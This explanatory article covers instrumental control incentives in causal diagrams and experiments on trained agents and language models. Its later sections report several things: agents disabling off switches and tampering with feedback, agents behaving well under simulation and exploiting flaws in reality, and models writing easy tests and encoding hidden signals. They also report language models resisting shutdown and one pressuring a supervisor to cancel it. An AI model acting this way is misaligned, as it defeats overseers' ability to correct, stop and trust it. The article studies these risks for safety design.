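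Everitt, Fox and colleagues claim more broadly that nobody can infer most types of incentive without a causal model of the world. The theorem behind this claim, from Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), is about people rather than AI agents. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* gives the example of a company that filters job applicants partly by their contributions to open-source software. Applicants who know this will contribute more. The filter encourages them to improve if contributing makes people better engineers, but to game the filter if good engineers simply tend to contribute more.

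The theorem starts from a graph in which we know which variables are directly connected, but not which way the arrows point. For each connection, we can treat one variable as the quality to improve and let people change only the other. Assuming that people can always improve a quality by changing its causes, a filter that encourages improvement exists only if the arrow points towards the quality. A procedure that always found such a filter, or reported that there was none, would therefore reveal the direction of every arrow. Observational data generally can't determine those directions, so the procedure would need some causal knowledge.

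This doesn't prove the claim for most types of incentive, and Everitt, Fox and colleagues list extending the theorem as future work. For the ICI, though, the shortcut example already shows that no method can always find the answer from records of behaviour alone. Miller and colleagues also stress that their theorem rules out the task only when it is attempted without causal reasoning. Designers of AI systems are fairly well placed to do this reasoning because they choose what goes into the agent's score. A designer who wrote U = 2D can tell without an experiment whether the log matters.

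### One machine, two diagrams

Someone who knows all the causal facts still has to decide what to count as the agent and what to count as its goal. Carey credits Paul Christiano with an example that uses a Q-learner, a program that learns to estimate the reward each action will bring and picks the action with the highest estimate.

A Q-learner trained on the button example would learn a score of 5 for leaving the button alone and 9 for blocking it, so it would block the button. The natural diagram shows a single agent maximising reward. The future state of the world, here the button, lies on the path from the decision to the reward, so the graph admits an instrumental control incentive (ICI) on it.

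But we can also describe the program more literally, as something that looks up two numbers and picks the larger. Its utility is then the learned score. The decision still affects the button, and the button affects the reward, but no arrow leads from the button or the reward to the score.

| | Drawn as maximising reward | Drawn as maximising its learned score |
|---|---|---|
| Utility from blocking | 9 | 9 |
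| Utility if the button then behaved as if left alone | 4 | 9 |
| ICI on the button? | Yes | No |

The program is the same in both columns and blocks the button in both. In the right-hand column, its effect on the button counts as a side effect, even though training has fitted that effect closely to the reward. In 2019, Everitt and colleagues pointed out that different algorithms and training methods can give different diagrams, which helps designers choose an algorithm and training method. Such differences are much less helpful when the two diagrams describe the same algorithm.

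An actor-critic system raises the same problem with two components. The critic predicts the reward for each action, and the actor uses those predictions to choose one. Kenton and colleagues model the actor as maximising the predicted reward for its chosen action, and the critic as minimising the squared difference between predicted and actual reward. In the button example, an accurate critic predicts a reward of 9 for blocking, so the actor blocks. The actor's objective doesn't depend on the button, because the prediction stays at 9 whatever happens next. The critic's objective depends only on accuracy, not on whether the reward is high or low. Yet the two together behave just like an agent that seeks a high reward.

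Christiano used this example in 2019 to question whether incentive analysis was reliable at all. A reasonable-looking diagram with a single agent implies that the system isn't trying to influence the state of the world or the reward. Kenton and colleagues agree that this implication is wrong.

### Checking what adapts

"Discovering Agents" proposes an experimental test for which variables to draw as decisions. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. The simplest example is a mouse on an icy strip of three squares. The mouse starts in the middle and chooses left or right, but slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right finds it 70% of the time and going left 30%. If the experimenters lower that probability to 0.1, the percentages swap, and a mouse that has had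 time to learn this will start going left.

A variable is a decision if the rule that sets it adapts when something else changes, but stops adapting once the variable no longer affects anything downstream. The mouse's choice is a decision because the mouse would have no reason to adapt if its choice didn't affect where it ended up. A variable is a utility if the agent still adapts to changes in it when nothing further depends on it. The cheese is a utility, but the mouse's position isn't, because the mouse would stop caring about the ice if its position had nothing to do with finding cheese.

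To apply the test to the Q-learner, we disconnect the blocking mechanism and retrain the program. It then learns a score of 4 for blocking instead of 9, and leaves the button alone. Its choice therefore adapts to how the button works, but so does the table of scores, which the literal diagram showed as a fixed part of the world.

Kenton and colleagues conclude that the graphical tests are reliable only when nothing except the agent's decision rule adapts in this way. They check this with a mechanised causal graph, which adds a node for each variable to represent the rule that sets it. The literal diagram of the Q-learner fails the check, so its "no incentive" result isn't reliable. In the actor-critic system, both the actor's choice and the critic's scores pass the test for decisions, so the detailed diagram has two agents and the single-agent definition of an ICI doesn't apply. A coarser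 diagram that merges them into one reward-maximiser is also accurate, and it admits an ICI on both the state and the reward.

The same check reveals an ambiguity in the recommender that *Agent Incentives* redesigned to maximise predicted clicks. The paper's diagram has no arrow from the user's influenced opinions to the score. But if the designers trained the prediction model on past users, a change in how people react to posts would change the predictions, and therefore the choice of posts. Kenton and colleagues suspect that *Agent Incentives* assumed a different kind of prediction model. The ordinary diagram is the same for both kinds, so it can't show whether the redesign was safe.

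This repair still leaves some choices to the person drawing the diagram, such as whether to include the training process. A thermostat won't adapt if somebody swaps the heater for a cooler, but its designers would have built it differently had they known about the swap. By this definition, the thermostat counts as an agent only if the diagram includes its design process. The same goes for a Q-learner whose scores no longer change and its training. For safety purposes it seems right to include training, since training produced the habit of blocking the button.

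The answer also depends on which variables the diagram includes. If it leaves out the real utility, the test labels the variables that feed into that utility as utilities. If it leaves out a decision, the variables that the decision directly affects look like decisions. Carey accepts that the approach remains sensitive to these choices. Kenton and colleagues advise including only variables that somebody could both measure and set, and choosing them so that no value of one rules out a value of another. For example, "the button is up" and "the button is down" shouldn't be separate variables, because no intervention could make both true.

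### Agents with several decisions

The theorems about control cover agents that make one decision, but most agents make many. Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe two ways to apply the theorems to agents that make several. The first is to fix the rules for every decision except one, as in the shutdown and reward tampering diagrams, though a real agent would often revise its other decisions when its circumstances changed. The second is to treat the whole policy as one decision, which lets all the decisions adapt together. But then we can't tell which decision an incentive belongs to, and the method doesn't work if agents with different goals make the decisions.

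Whether there is an ICI can depend on how we fix the other decisions. In Carey's example, an agent sets the two digits of a combination lock one after the other. The code is 9, 9, and the agent scores 1 if the lock opens and 0 if it doesn't. If it has set the first digit to 9, it does best to choose 9 again, and its score would fall to 0 if the second digit were changed to 4, so there is an ICI on the second digit. If it has set the first digit to 8, there is no ICI, because the lock stays shut whatever the second digit is.

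Carey therefore defines four versions of a multi-decision incentive. Each fixes the agent's other decisions according to some policy and then applies the single-decision definition. The versions differ in which policies the incentive must exist under.

| The incentive must be present under | ICI on the lock's second digit? |
|---|---|
| Every policy | No |
| Every optimal policy | Yes |
| At least one optimal policy | Yes |
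| At least one policy of any kind | Yes |

An incentive that meets one of these conditions also meets all those below it. The two conditions about optimal policies suit a fully trained agent, while the other two also cover agents that perform poorly.

An agent that makes several decisions can have an ICI on something it observes, which is impossible for an agent that makes only one. Suppose the agent in the button example starts with a random memo and can give up 0.2 points to make it accurate before reading it. Its best strategy is to do so, then block the button only if the memo reads "wants to stop the agent". This yields 9.5 − 0.2 = 9.3 points, compared with 9 for always blocking. If the agent gave up the 0.2 points but the memo stayed random, the same strategy would yield only 6.8, so the agent has an ICI on the memo at the earlier decision. The ICI disappears if we fix the later decision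 as "always block", because the memo then makes no difference.

The single-decision test is still sound for agents like this. To check one decision, we turn all the others into ordinary variables and look for a directed path from that decision through X to a utility. Carey proves that if there is no such path, none of the four versions of the ICI on X is present at that decision. This holds because a policy for the other decisions supplies functions for those variables, and the test already covers every function they could have. A designer can therefore check an agent's decisions one at a time, without knowing how it will make the others.

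Whether the test is complete depends on the version of the incentive. It is complete for incentives that have to appear under only one policy, optimal or not, because we can choose any rules for the other decisions. It is also complete for incentives that have to appear under at least one optimal policy. The copying model from the single-decision proof still works there, since a later decision on the path can copy what it observes and still achieve the top score.

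The test is not complete for incentives that must be present under every optimal policy. Consider the graph

$$D_1 \to X \to D_2 \to U.$$

Whatever the model's functions are, the agent can choose the best value for $D_2$ without looking at X. Some optimal policy therefore makes $D_1$ irrelevant, so no model with this graph has an instrumental control incentive (ICI) on X under every optimal policy. The graphical test still can't rule out an ICI on X, because X lies on a directed path from $D_1$ to U.

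Removing useless information links first, as the test for value of control does, would fix this example. To do that in general, we would need to know exactly which observations are useless when there are several decisions. When Carey wrote in June 2024, this was still an open question for agents that can forget something useful, a case that van Merwijk and colleagues' test doesn't cover.

An agent can use one decision to pass information to another. In one of Carey's constructions, removing an observation lowers the best attainable score from 10.99 to 10.95, so the observation is useful. Carey then adds two more decisions that seem only to pass a value along. The agent can encode the missing information in those decisions and score 11 without the observation.

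### Missing arrows

A "no incentive" result is worthless if the designer has overlooked the channel that the agent would use. Suppose the test rules out an ICI on the shutdown button because the designers have put it on an isolated circuit. But the agent can send email, and a technician who reads that the button is faulty will disconnect it. The real graph contains the path

$$D \to \text{technician} \to B \to U.$$

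If the agent loses 1 point for writing the email, it scores 9 if it sends the email and 5 if it doesn't. The designers applied the test correctly, but the agent still has the same reason to interfere.

Drawing an arrow for an influence that doesn't exist is a much safer mistake than omitting a real one, because it can only cause a false alarm. Designers should draw the arrow when in doubt, but they can't do this everywhere, since a diagram with every conceivable arrow would rule out almost no incentives.

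An ICI on the button needs a path from the decision to the button and another from the button to the utility, so it helps to break both. Suppose the designers isolate the circuit and also give the agent exactly 10 points on shutdown, so that its utility doesn't depend on the button. Neither path exists, and one overlooked arrow can't create both, because an arrow that belonged to both would complete a loop. If the agent turns out to be able to reach the technician, it can affect the button but gains nothing by doing so. If it turns out to get 9 points on shutdown instead of 10, it would gain from keeping the button up but still can't affect it.

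Other agents can add causal paths that are especially hard to draw. Carey points out that if another player observes the agent's policy and responds to it, the policy can have effects along paths missing from the original graph. Multi-agent diagrams, which give each agent its own decisions and utilities, can represent this player, but Carey leaves the full analysis of incentives in such diagrams to future work.

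### Structures that change

Sometimes the arrows change while the agent is running. Suppose the agent starts without administrator rights, which it needs to block the button. A designer might draw one diagram for the agent with those rights and another for the agent without them, and the second would show no ICI on the button. But if the agent can ask for the rights at a loss of 0.5 points, and somebody always grants them, it would score 8.5 by asking and then blocking, and 5 by doing neither. The agent gains by moving from the second situation to the first, but neither diagram shows that it can make this move.

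Separate diagrams worked for the counterfactual oracle only because the oracle couldn't influence the coin flip that determined which of its two modes applied. If the agent can influence which structure applies, the designer needs a single diagram that contains every arrow that might come to exist, with the administrator rights as a variable. This diagram will show the incentive, though it may also show incentives that the agent doesn't have.

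*Agent Incentives* acknowledges that causal diagrams cannot easily represent relationships that change over time. Carey suggests developing similar tests for probability trees and game trees, though these trees would be as unwieldy as the decision trees that influence diagrams replaced.

### Agents that do not reason causally

An ICI is a fact about the agent's situation, so an agent can act on one without understanding causes. The Q-learner stores two numbers in a table and has no concept of a button. It blocks the button because it tried both actions during training and blocking brought more reward.

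An agent that learns from records instead of its own experiments may try to block the button even when it gains nothing by doing so. Suppose that blocking doesn't work, so the button goes down whenever the overseer wants it to, and that the human operators who produced the records blocked it only on days when the overseer had no wish to stop anything. In the records, blocking always comes with a score of 9 and leaving the button alone with a score of 0. A system that learns from this correlation will block every time and average 4, when it could have had 5 by leaving the button alone. The correct diagram has no arrow from the decision to the button, so there is no ICI on the button. The test correctly shows that the agent has nothing to gain through the button, but it doesn't show whether the agent has learned this.

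There is some reason to expect more capable agents to make fewer mistakes of this kind. In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Richens and Everitt prove that an agent's behaviour reveals the causal structure of its environment if the agent acts optimally under a wide enough range of changes. More precisely, for almost all models that meet their assumptions, anyone who knows the optimal policy under every mixture of certain interventions can work out the causal graph and the probabilities for all the variables that influence the utility.

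The proof relies on finding the point at which the agent switches from one decision to another. In the button example, suppose the button works normally with probability q, and otherwise something holds it up regardless. If the overseer wants to stop the agent with probability p, blocking gains the agent an expected 10pq points and loses it 1. An optimal agent that knows q therefore blocks when q is above 1/(10p). Somebody who sees it switch at q = 0.2 can infer that p is 0.5 without asking the overseer. An agent that always switches at the right point must, in effect, have learned p.

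Carey is cautious about relying on this theorem because real systems don't respond well to every change, so they needn't have a full causal model. If they do have one, it may be spread across millions of weights where designers can't easily read or edit it. These limits matter most for remedies that tell an agent to ignore one of its effects. To stop a recommender from exploiting its influence on users' opinions, for example, designers need either the system's own causal model of that influence or data on how opinions would develop without it. The theorem is even less help with measuring an ICI, because it concerns what agents learn about interventions, while the ICI is defined by a nested counterfactual that no intervention can produce.

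## Do trained systems act on these incentives?

Trained systems sometimes act on the incentives that a diagram shows, but whether they do depends heavily on how they learn. The theory describes an agent with an optimal policy, and training may not produce one.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, name the steps between a system having an incentive and acting on it. An incentive is present if a behaviour would improve the system's performance. It is revealed to a learner that would pick up the behaviour given enough capacity and training, and pursued by a learner that does it. For example, a recommender that predicts clicks could improve its accuracy by driving away unpredictable users. But an algorithm that gets no information about how its recommendations change the audience won't learn to do this, so the incentive is present but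 hidden. The definitions and graphical tests for control cover only which incentives are present.

### When an overseer overrides the agent

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) compares four learning algorithms in tasks where something can replace the agent's chosen action with another. In one task, the agent walks across a grid to a goal, and a supervisor may stop it from moving unless it first disables its off switch. Two of the algorithms learned to disable the switch and the other two learned to leave it alone, although all four had the same task and rewards.

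The algorithms differ in how they estimate the value of later steps. Suppose the agent can give up 1 point to disable its off switch, and its next step is worth 10. If the switch still works, half the time the overseer replaces that step with "stop", which is worth 0.

An evolution strategy tries whole policies and keeps those with the highest total reward. Leaving the switch alone yields 5 and disabling it yields 9, so the strategy disables the switch. Q-learning values the next step by the best action available there, which is "continue". When the overseer intervenes, the program records a score of 0 for "stop", the action that took place, and "continue" keeps its score of 10. Q-learning therefore estimates that leaving the switch alone is worth 10, compared with 9 for disabling it.

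The other two algorithms are versions of Sarsa, which estimates the value of the next step from a particular action instead of the best one. "Empirical" Sarsa uses the action actually taken, even if it was an override, while "virtual" Sarsa uses the action its own policy would have chosen. The table gives the values for this small example, followed by what the algorithms did in the experiments.

| Algorithm | Estimated value of leaving the switch | Estimated value of disabling it | Disabled the switch in the experiment? | Drank the whisky? |
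|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 10 | 9 | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | 10 | 9 | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | 5 | 9 | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | 5 | 9 | Yes | No |

The last column comes from a task in which the agent can drink whisky on its way to the goal. Drinking it earns a small reward but makes many of the agent's later actions random. The algorithms that ignored the overseer's overrides also ignored the effects of the whisky, so an agent that is safe because it ignores overrides may fail to protect itself from damage.

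The Q-learner described earlier did block its button, because it made only one decision and the shutdown was a consequence of that decision. Here the shutdown replaces a later decision. Designers can sometimes choose between these arrangements by deciding which action the program records.

A third task tested whether agents would learn to look honest. The agent asks to work in a simulation or in reality, and gets the opposite of what it asked for 10% of the time. Completing the task properly earns 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns one more point in either case. Before the agent does any real work, a supervisor simulates its policy. If the agent exploits the flaw in the simulation, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent scores −3.

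The evolution strategy learned to behave properly in the simulation and exploit the flaw in reality, for an average score of 2.7. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa asked for the real task and exploited the flaw in both places, so the supervisor kept catching them and they averaged −2.6. Empirical Sarsa asked for the simulation and exploited the flaw there, averaging 0.6. An agent that behaved properly in both places would have averaged 1.8. Each algorithm's policy was the same in all 100 training runs. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa are preferable despite scoring lowest, because they make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

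They explain these results by drawing an influence diagram of what each algorithm optimises, which can differ from the diagram of the task. The diagram for Q-learning has no arrow from the overseer's rule to the agent's actions, so the agent has no incentive to get around the rule. The diagram for empirical Sarsa has that arrow only for future steps, which is why the algorithm avoided the supervised task but didn't clean up its behaviour in the simulation.

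Designers who want to predict how a trained system will behave should therefore draw the second kind of diagram. The convergence proofs behind it cover small learners that keep a table of values and try every action in every situation indefinitely, but not large neural networks, which do neither.

### Learners that should care only about the present

Making an agent short-sighted seems like a simple way to stop it from influencing its own future. Krueger and colleagues tested this with an agent that repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Cooperating loses the agent half a point now but gains it a full point in the next round. An agent trained only on the current round's reward should always defect.

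A basic learner passed this test. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Cooperation became common, especially in large populations, even though the reward function had not changed. A learner that had cooperated in the previous round tended to have a higher reward at selection, so the procedure copied it.

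Q-learning sometimes failed without any such procedure. In three of five runs it cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time, although its settings gave no weight to future rewards. The program usually repeats its last action, so it mostly cooperates just after cooperating, when the reward is 0, and defects just after defecting, when the reward is −½. Cooperating therefore looks about as good as defecting, even though defecting would earn half a point more than cooperating in any round.

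When only the current reward counts, the diagram correctly shows that the agent has no incentive to cooperate. But it doesn't predict what this learner does, because the learner responds to a correlation that its own repeated behavior created.

As a remedy, the researchers rotated learners through copies of the environment, so that a different learner benefited from each cooperative act. This mostly worked in the simple tests but failed in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training produced more accurate recommenders that also changed their users' interests more. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, so good behaviour in a weak system may not persist in a stronger one.

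### Asking about one action while taking another

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) studied agents that could tamper with their own feedback. The agents collected apples in a simulated 3D world, where the distance between two blocks represented the feedback. They could change the feedback by pushing or carrying the blocks.

The decoupled approval method has the agent take one action and ask for approval of another, which it picks separately using the same policy. Suppose the overseer gives an honest action 1 point and a tampering action 0, but tampering adds 10 to whatever score arrives next. In ordinary training the agent receives 10 for tampering and 1 for honest work, so it learns to tamper. With decoupled approval, suppose the agent tampers half the time. This adds 5 points on average whichever action it asks about,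 so tampering scores 5 and honest work scores 6.

The agent doesn't carry out the action in the question, so that action can't affect its own score. The proof assumes that tampering raises all scores equally. It doesn't cover an action that raises only its own score, for example by persuading the overseer that the action was a good idea.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
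|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback the agent could not tamper with | 6% | 14.8 |

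The last row shows that agents disturb the blocks by accident about 6% of the time. The detector had worked well on an agent that wasn't trained against it, but the new agent learned to tamper without setting it off. The agents that sought approval for the action they took usually tampered only when they came across the blocks on the way to the apples. Their training was short-sighted, so they gained nothing by going to look for the blocks.

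Decoupled Q-learning corrects for the agent asking about some actions more often than others. Without this small programming detail, the tampering rate rose from 12% to 19%, although the feedback was the same. Uesato and colleagues conclude that we can't always tell what an algorithm optimises from its reward function, so they analyse the learning process directly.

The approval in these experiments came from a network that had already learned the task from accurate rewards. A human overseer would make more mistakes and find it harder to judge actions that nobody has carried out.

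### Removing the path to later rewards

*MONA*, the method that trains an agent on the reward and approval for one step at a time, comes closest to a direct test of the theory on language models. The experiments compared agents trained with and without the path to later rewards, keeping the feedback for each step the same.

They informally describe an instrumental control incentive (ICI) as meaning that the agent could gain by controlling a variable directly, but this describes value of control. They also write that the agent "has" incentives that the graph only admits. Neither error affects their conclusion that the agent has no ICI on later states and rewards, because a variable with no path to the score can have neither value of control nor an ICI.

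In one experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It was rewarded first for writing correct tests, then for how many of them the program passed. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, and it scored well in training but badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, it scored lower in training but higher on the good tests. Both versions tried easy tests during training, but only ordinary training rewarded the test-writing step for making the next step easier.

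In another experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly. The ordinarily trained model learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, that model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's stayed about the same. This is good evidence because the researchers intervened on nationality itself instead of relying on the model's explanations.

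The hidden signals came back when the researchers based approval on outcomes. They let a fixed model make the loan decision and used the result to score the summary. This created a new path,

$$\text{summary} \to \text{fixed model's decision} \to \text{approval},$$

and the agent learned to influence the fixed model. The theorem had not failed. The approval now depended on a consequence that the original diagram left out.

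MONA also can't prevent cheating that takes only one step, such as writing a program that hard-codes the expected answers. It doesn't guarantee that a model won't pursue longer plans for reasons it acquired elsewhere in training. And it rules out some very good long plans because the overseer doesn't understand them.

### Language models and shutdown requests

Nobody can write down the score that a trained language model maximises, so researchers give the model a task that shutdown would interrupt and record what it does.

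*Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes a study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they told the models that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

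Instructions greatly affected how often the models resisted shutdown. An instruction to comply reduced resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Adding that the models should comply even if doing so interfered with the task reduced Grok 4's rate to 67%, and stating that compliance took priority over every other instruction reduced it to 2%.

*ShutdownMod*, published in October 2026, tests newer models on much more varied tasks. It inserts shutdown requests into recordings of AI agents at work and gives the models a way to check whether a request has an authorised signature. It tests seven models on 50 recordings from each of three sources, with six kinds of request at ten points in each recording, for a total of 63,000 tests. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line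 tasks, and 1.4% on real conversations with software developers.

The researchers also ran a smaller set of tests without the signature system. In a third set, they hid a shutdown request in a file that the agent would read during its task. Stopping is a mistake in this set because the request doesn't come from the operator. The table shows the results on Terminal-Bench 2.

| Model | Did not comply, signature check available | Did not comply, no signature check | Stopped for a hidden request |
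|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Fable 5 shows how a single rate can mislead. It ignored 23% of requests that it had no way to verify, but it was also one of the hardest models to stop with a fake request, and it complied every time it could check the signature. Much of what looks like resistance may therefore be caution about who is asking. However, the signature system also came with instructions and a reminder, which may explain some of the difference between the two columns.

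These low rates cover only part of the shutdown problem, because ShutdownMod tests only how an agent responds once a shutdown request arrives. As the researchers acknowledge, an agent that manipulated its operator into never making the request would count as fully compliant. An ICI on the request would show up in this kind of manipulation. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* offers some evidence of such behaviour, recounting an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude 4 pressured a fictional supervisor to cancel a planned shutdown.

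### Other explanations for resistance

A model that resists shutdown to finish its task behaves as an ICI would lead us to expect, but the behaviour could have other causes.

The model may have misunderstood its instructions. In the ShutdownMod tests, some models took a token-budget warning to stop immediately as a reason to work faster. In the developer conversations, 18.5% of the responses counted as non-compliant agreed to stop but selected the option to postpone. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* reports that Google DeepMind's interpretability team repeated the maths experiment with three leading models and found that resistance disappeared once the instructions explained how to shut down.

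This is only partly a rival explanation, because instructions also give a model its goal. If the model interprets them to mean that people most want the task finished, it has an ICI on shutdown, because shutdown would prevent it from finishing. A clearer instruction then works like a larger penalty for blocking the shutdown button, which can stop the agent from blocking it but leaves the ICI in place. So the success of clear instructions doesn't rule out an ICI, but it does show that people can currently outweigh one with little effort.

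Doubts about authority were the most common stated reason for non-compliance on Terminal-Bench 2, at 38.6%, and most of these responses came from Qwen. Another 22% prioritized the task. In the developer conversations, 60.8% of the non-compliant responses came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine, so doubt can't explain all of the non-compliance. Stated reasons are also weak evidence, because a stated reason may not be the real cause and about half of the non-compliant responses on SWE-bench Verified gave no reason.

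A model may also recognise that it is being tested, and might then behave better than usual or treat the shutdown as part of a puzzle. *ShutdownMod* used two other language models to rate how much each transcript looked like a test, on a scale from 0 to 1. The benchmark transcripts averaged about 0.95 or higher, while the developer conversations averaged 0.79, close to the 0.81 for transcripts of ordinary use. The developer conversations are therefore more convincing evidence, although these ratings don't show whether the tested models recognised a test.

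Finally, a model might value staying on for its own sake, or have picked up a habit of self-preservation from human writing. When the DeepMind team told models they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system, the models no longer resisted, which is hard to reconcile with a strong wish to survive. However, Fortune (2026) reports on University of California research in which models acted to preserve other models. The researchers suggest the models may be copying human patterns or may be generally averse to harming other agents. An ICI that comes from the task can't explain this behaviour if the other model's survival doesn't affect the task.

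### An experiment that could separate them

Based on Ward and colleagues' definition of intent, researchers could try to tell these explanations apart by guaranteeing the result an agent seems to be seeking and checking whether it still acts. Carey describes Ward and colleagues' tests on language models as a behavioural analogue of the ICI.

For shutdown, researchers could give a model an action that stops a shutdown request from arriving but takes some of the time it has for its task. They could then vary whether another agent picks up the saved work after a shutdown and finishes it equally well, and whether the action actually stops the request. The model would need convincing evidence of these facts, such as records of earlier shutdowns.

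| Why the model acts | Action works, shutdown ends the task | Action works, another agent finishes the task | Action has no effect, shutdown ends the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| To finish the task | Acts | Doesn't act | Doesn't act |
| To keep itself running | Acts | Acts | Doesn't act |
| Out of habit | Acts | Acts | Acts |

Only the first row fits an ICI that comes from the task. To check whether the model doubts the instruction's authority or recognizes a test, the researchers would repeat all three versions with and without a verified signature, and in artificial and realistic settings. They should also tell the model whether shutdown takes priority over the task. If the pattern in the first row appeared only when they left this out, the model would have an ICI that a clear instruction can outweigh.

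Researchers could also subtract points for the action, increasing the penalty until the model stopped taking it. In the button example, this would correctly value the agent's effect on the button at 5 points. But the agent with the backup machine would also accept a penalty of as much as 5 points to move there, although it has no ICI on the button. To distinguish the two cases, researchers need to know what the agent would score if it moved but the button behaved as if it had stayed.

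### Why few practical studies followed

In June 2024, Carey called the use of this theory in designing real systems only a partial success. Besides the tests by Ward and colleagues and the simulated recommender by Farquhar and colleagues, the main practical developments were proposals to use ICIs to measure manipulation and in safety audits.

Carey thinks one obstacle to applying the tests is that somebody has to know the causal structure first. Most leading AI systems didn't use explicit causal models that could supply it, and data about users can be expensive. Redesigning a system to remove an incentive might also make it perform worse, which gives companies less reason to make the change.

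The experiments on learning algorithms largely avoided this problem because the researchers had built the environments and could remove one path, retrain the agent and compare the results. This is much harder for a company whose system interacts with millions of people.

The strength of an incentive is also hard to measure, because it depends on a nested counterfactual. Carey concludes that researchers will have to make extra assumptions about which variables are independent, or replace these definitions with ones that are easier to test.
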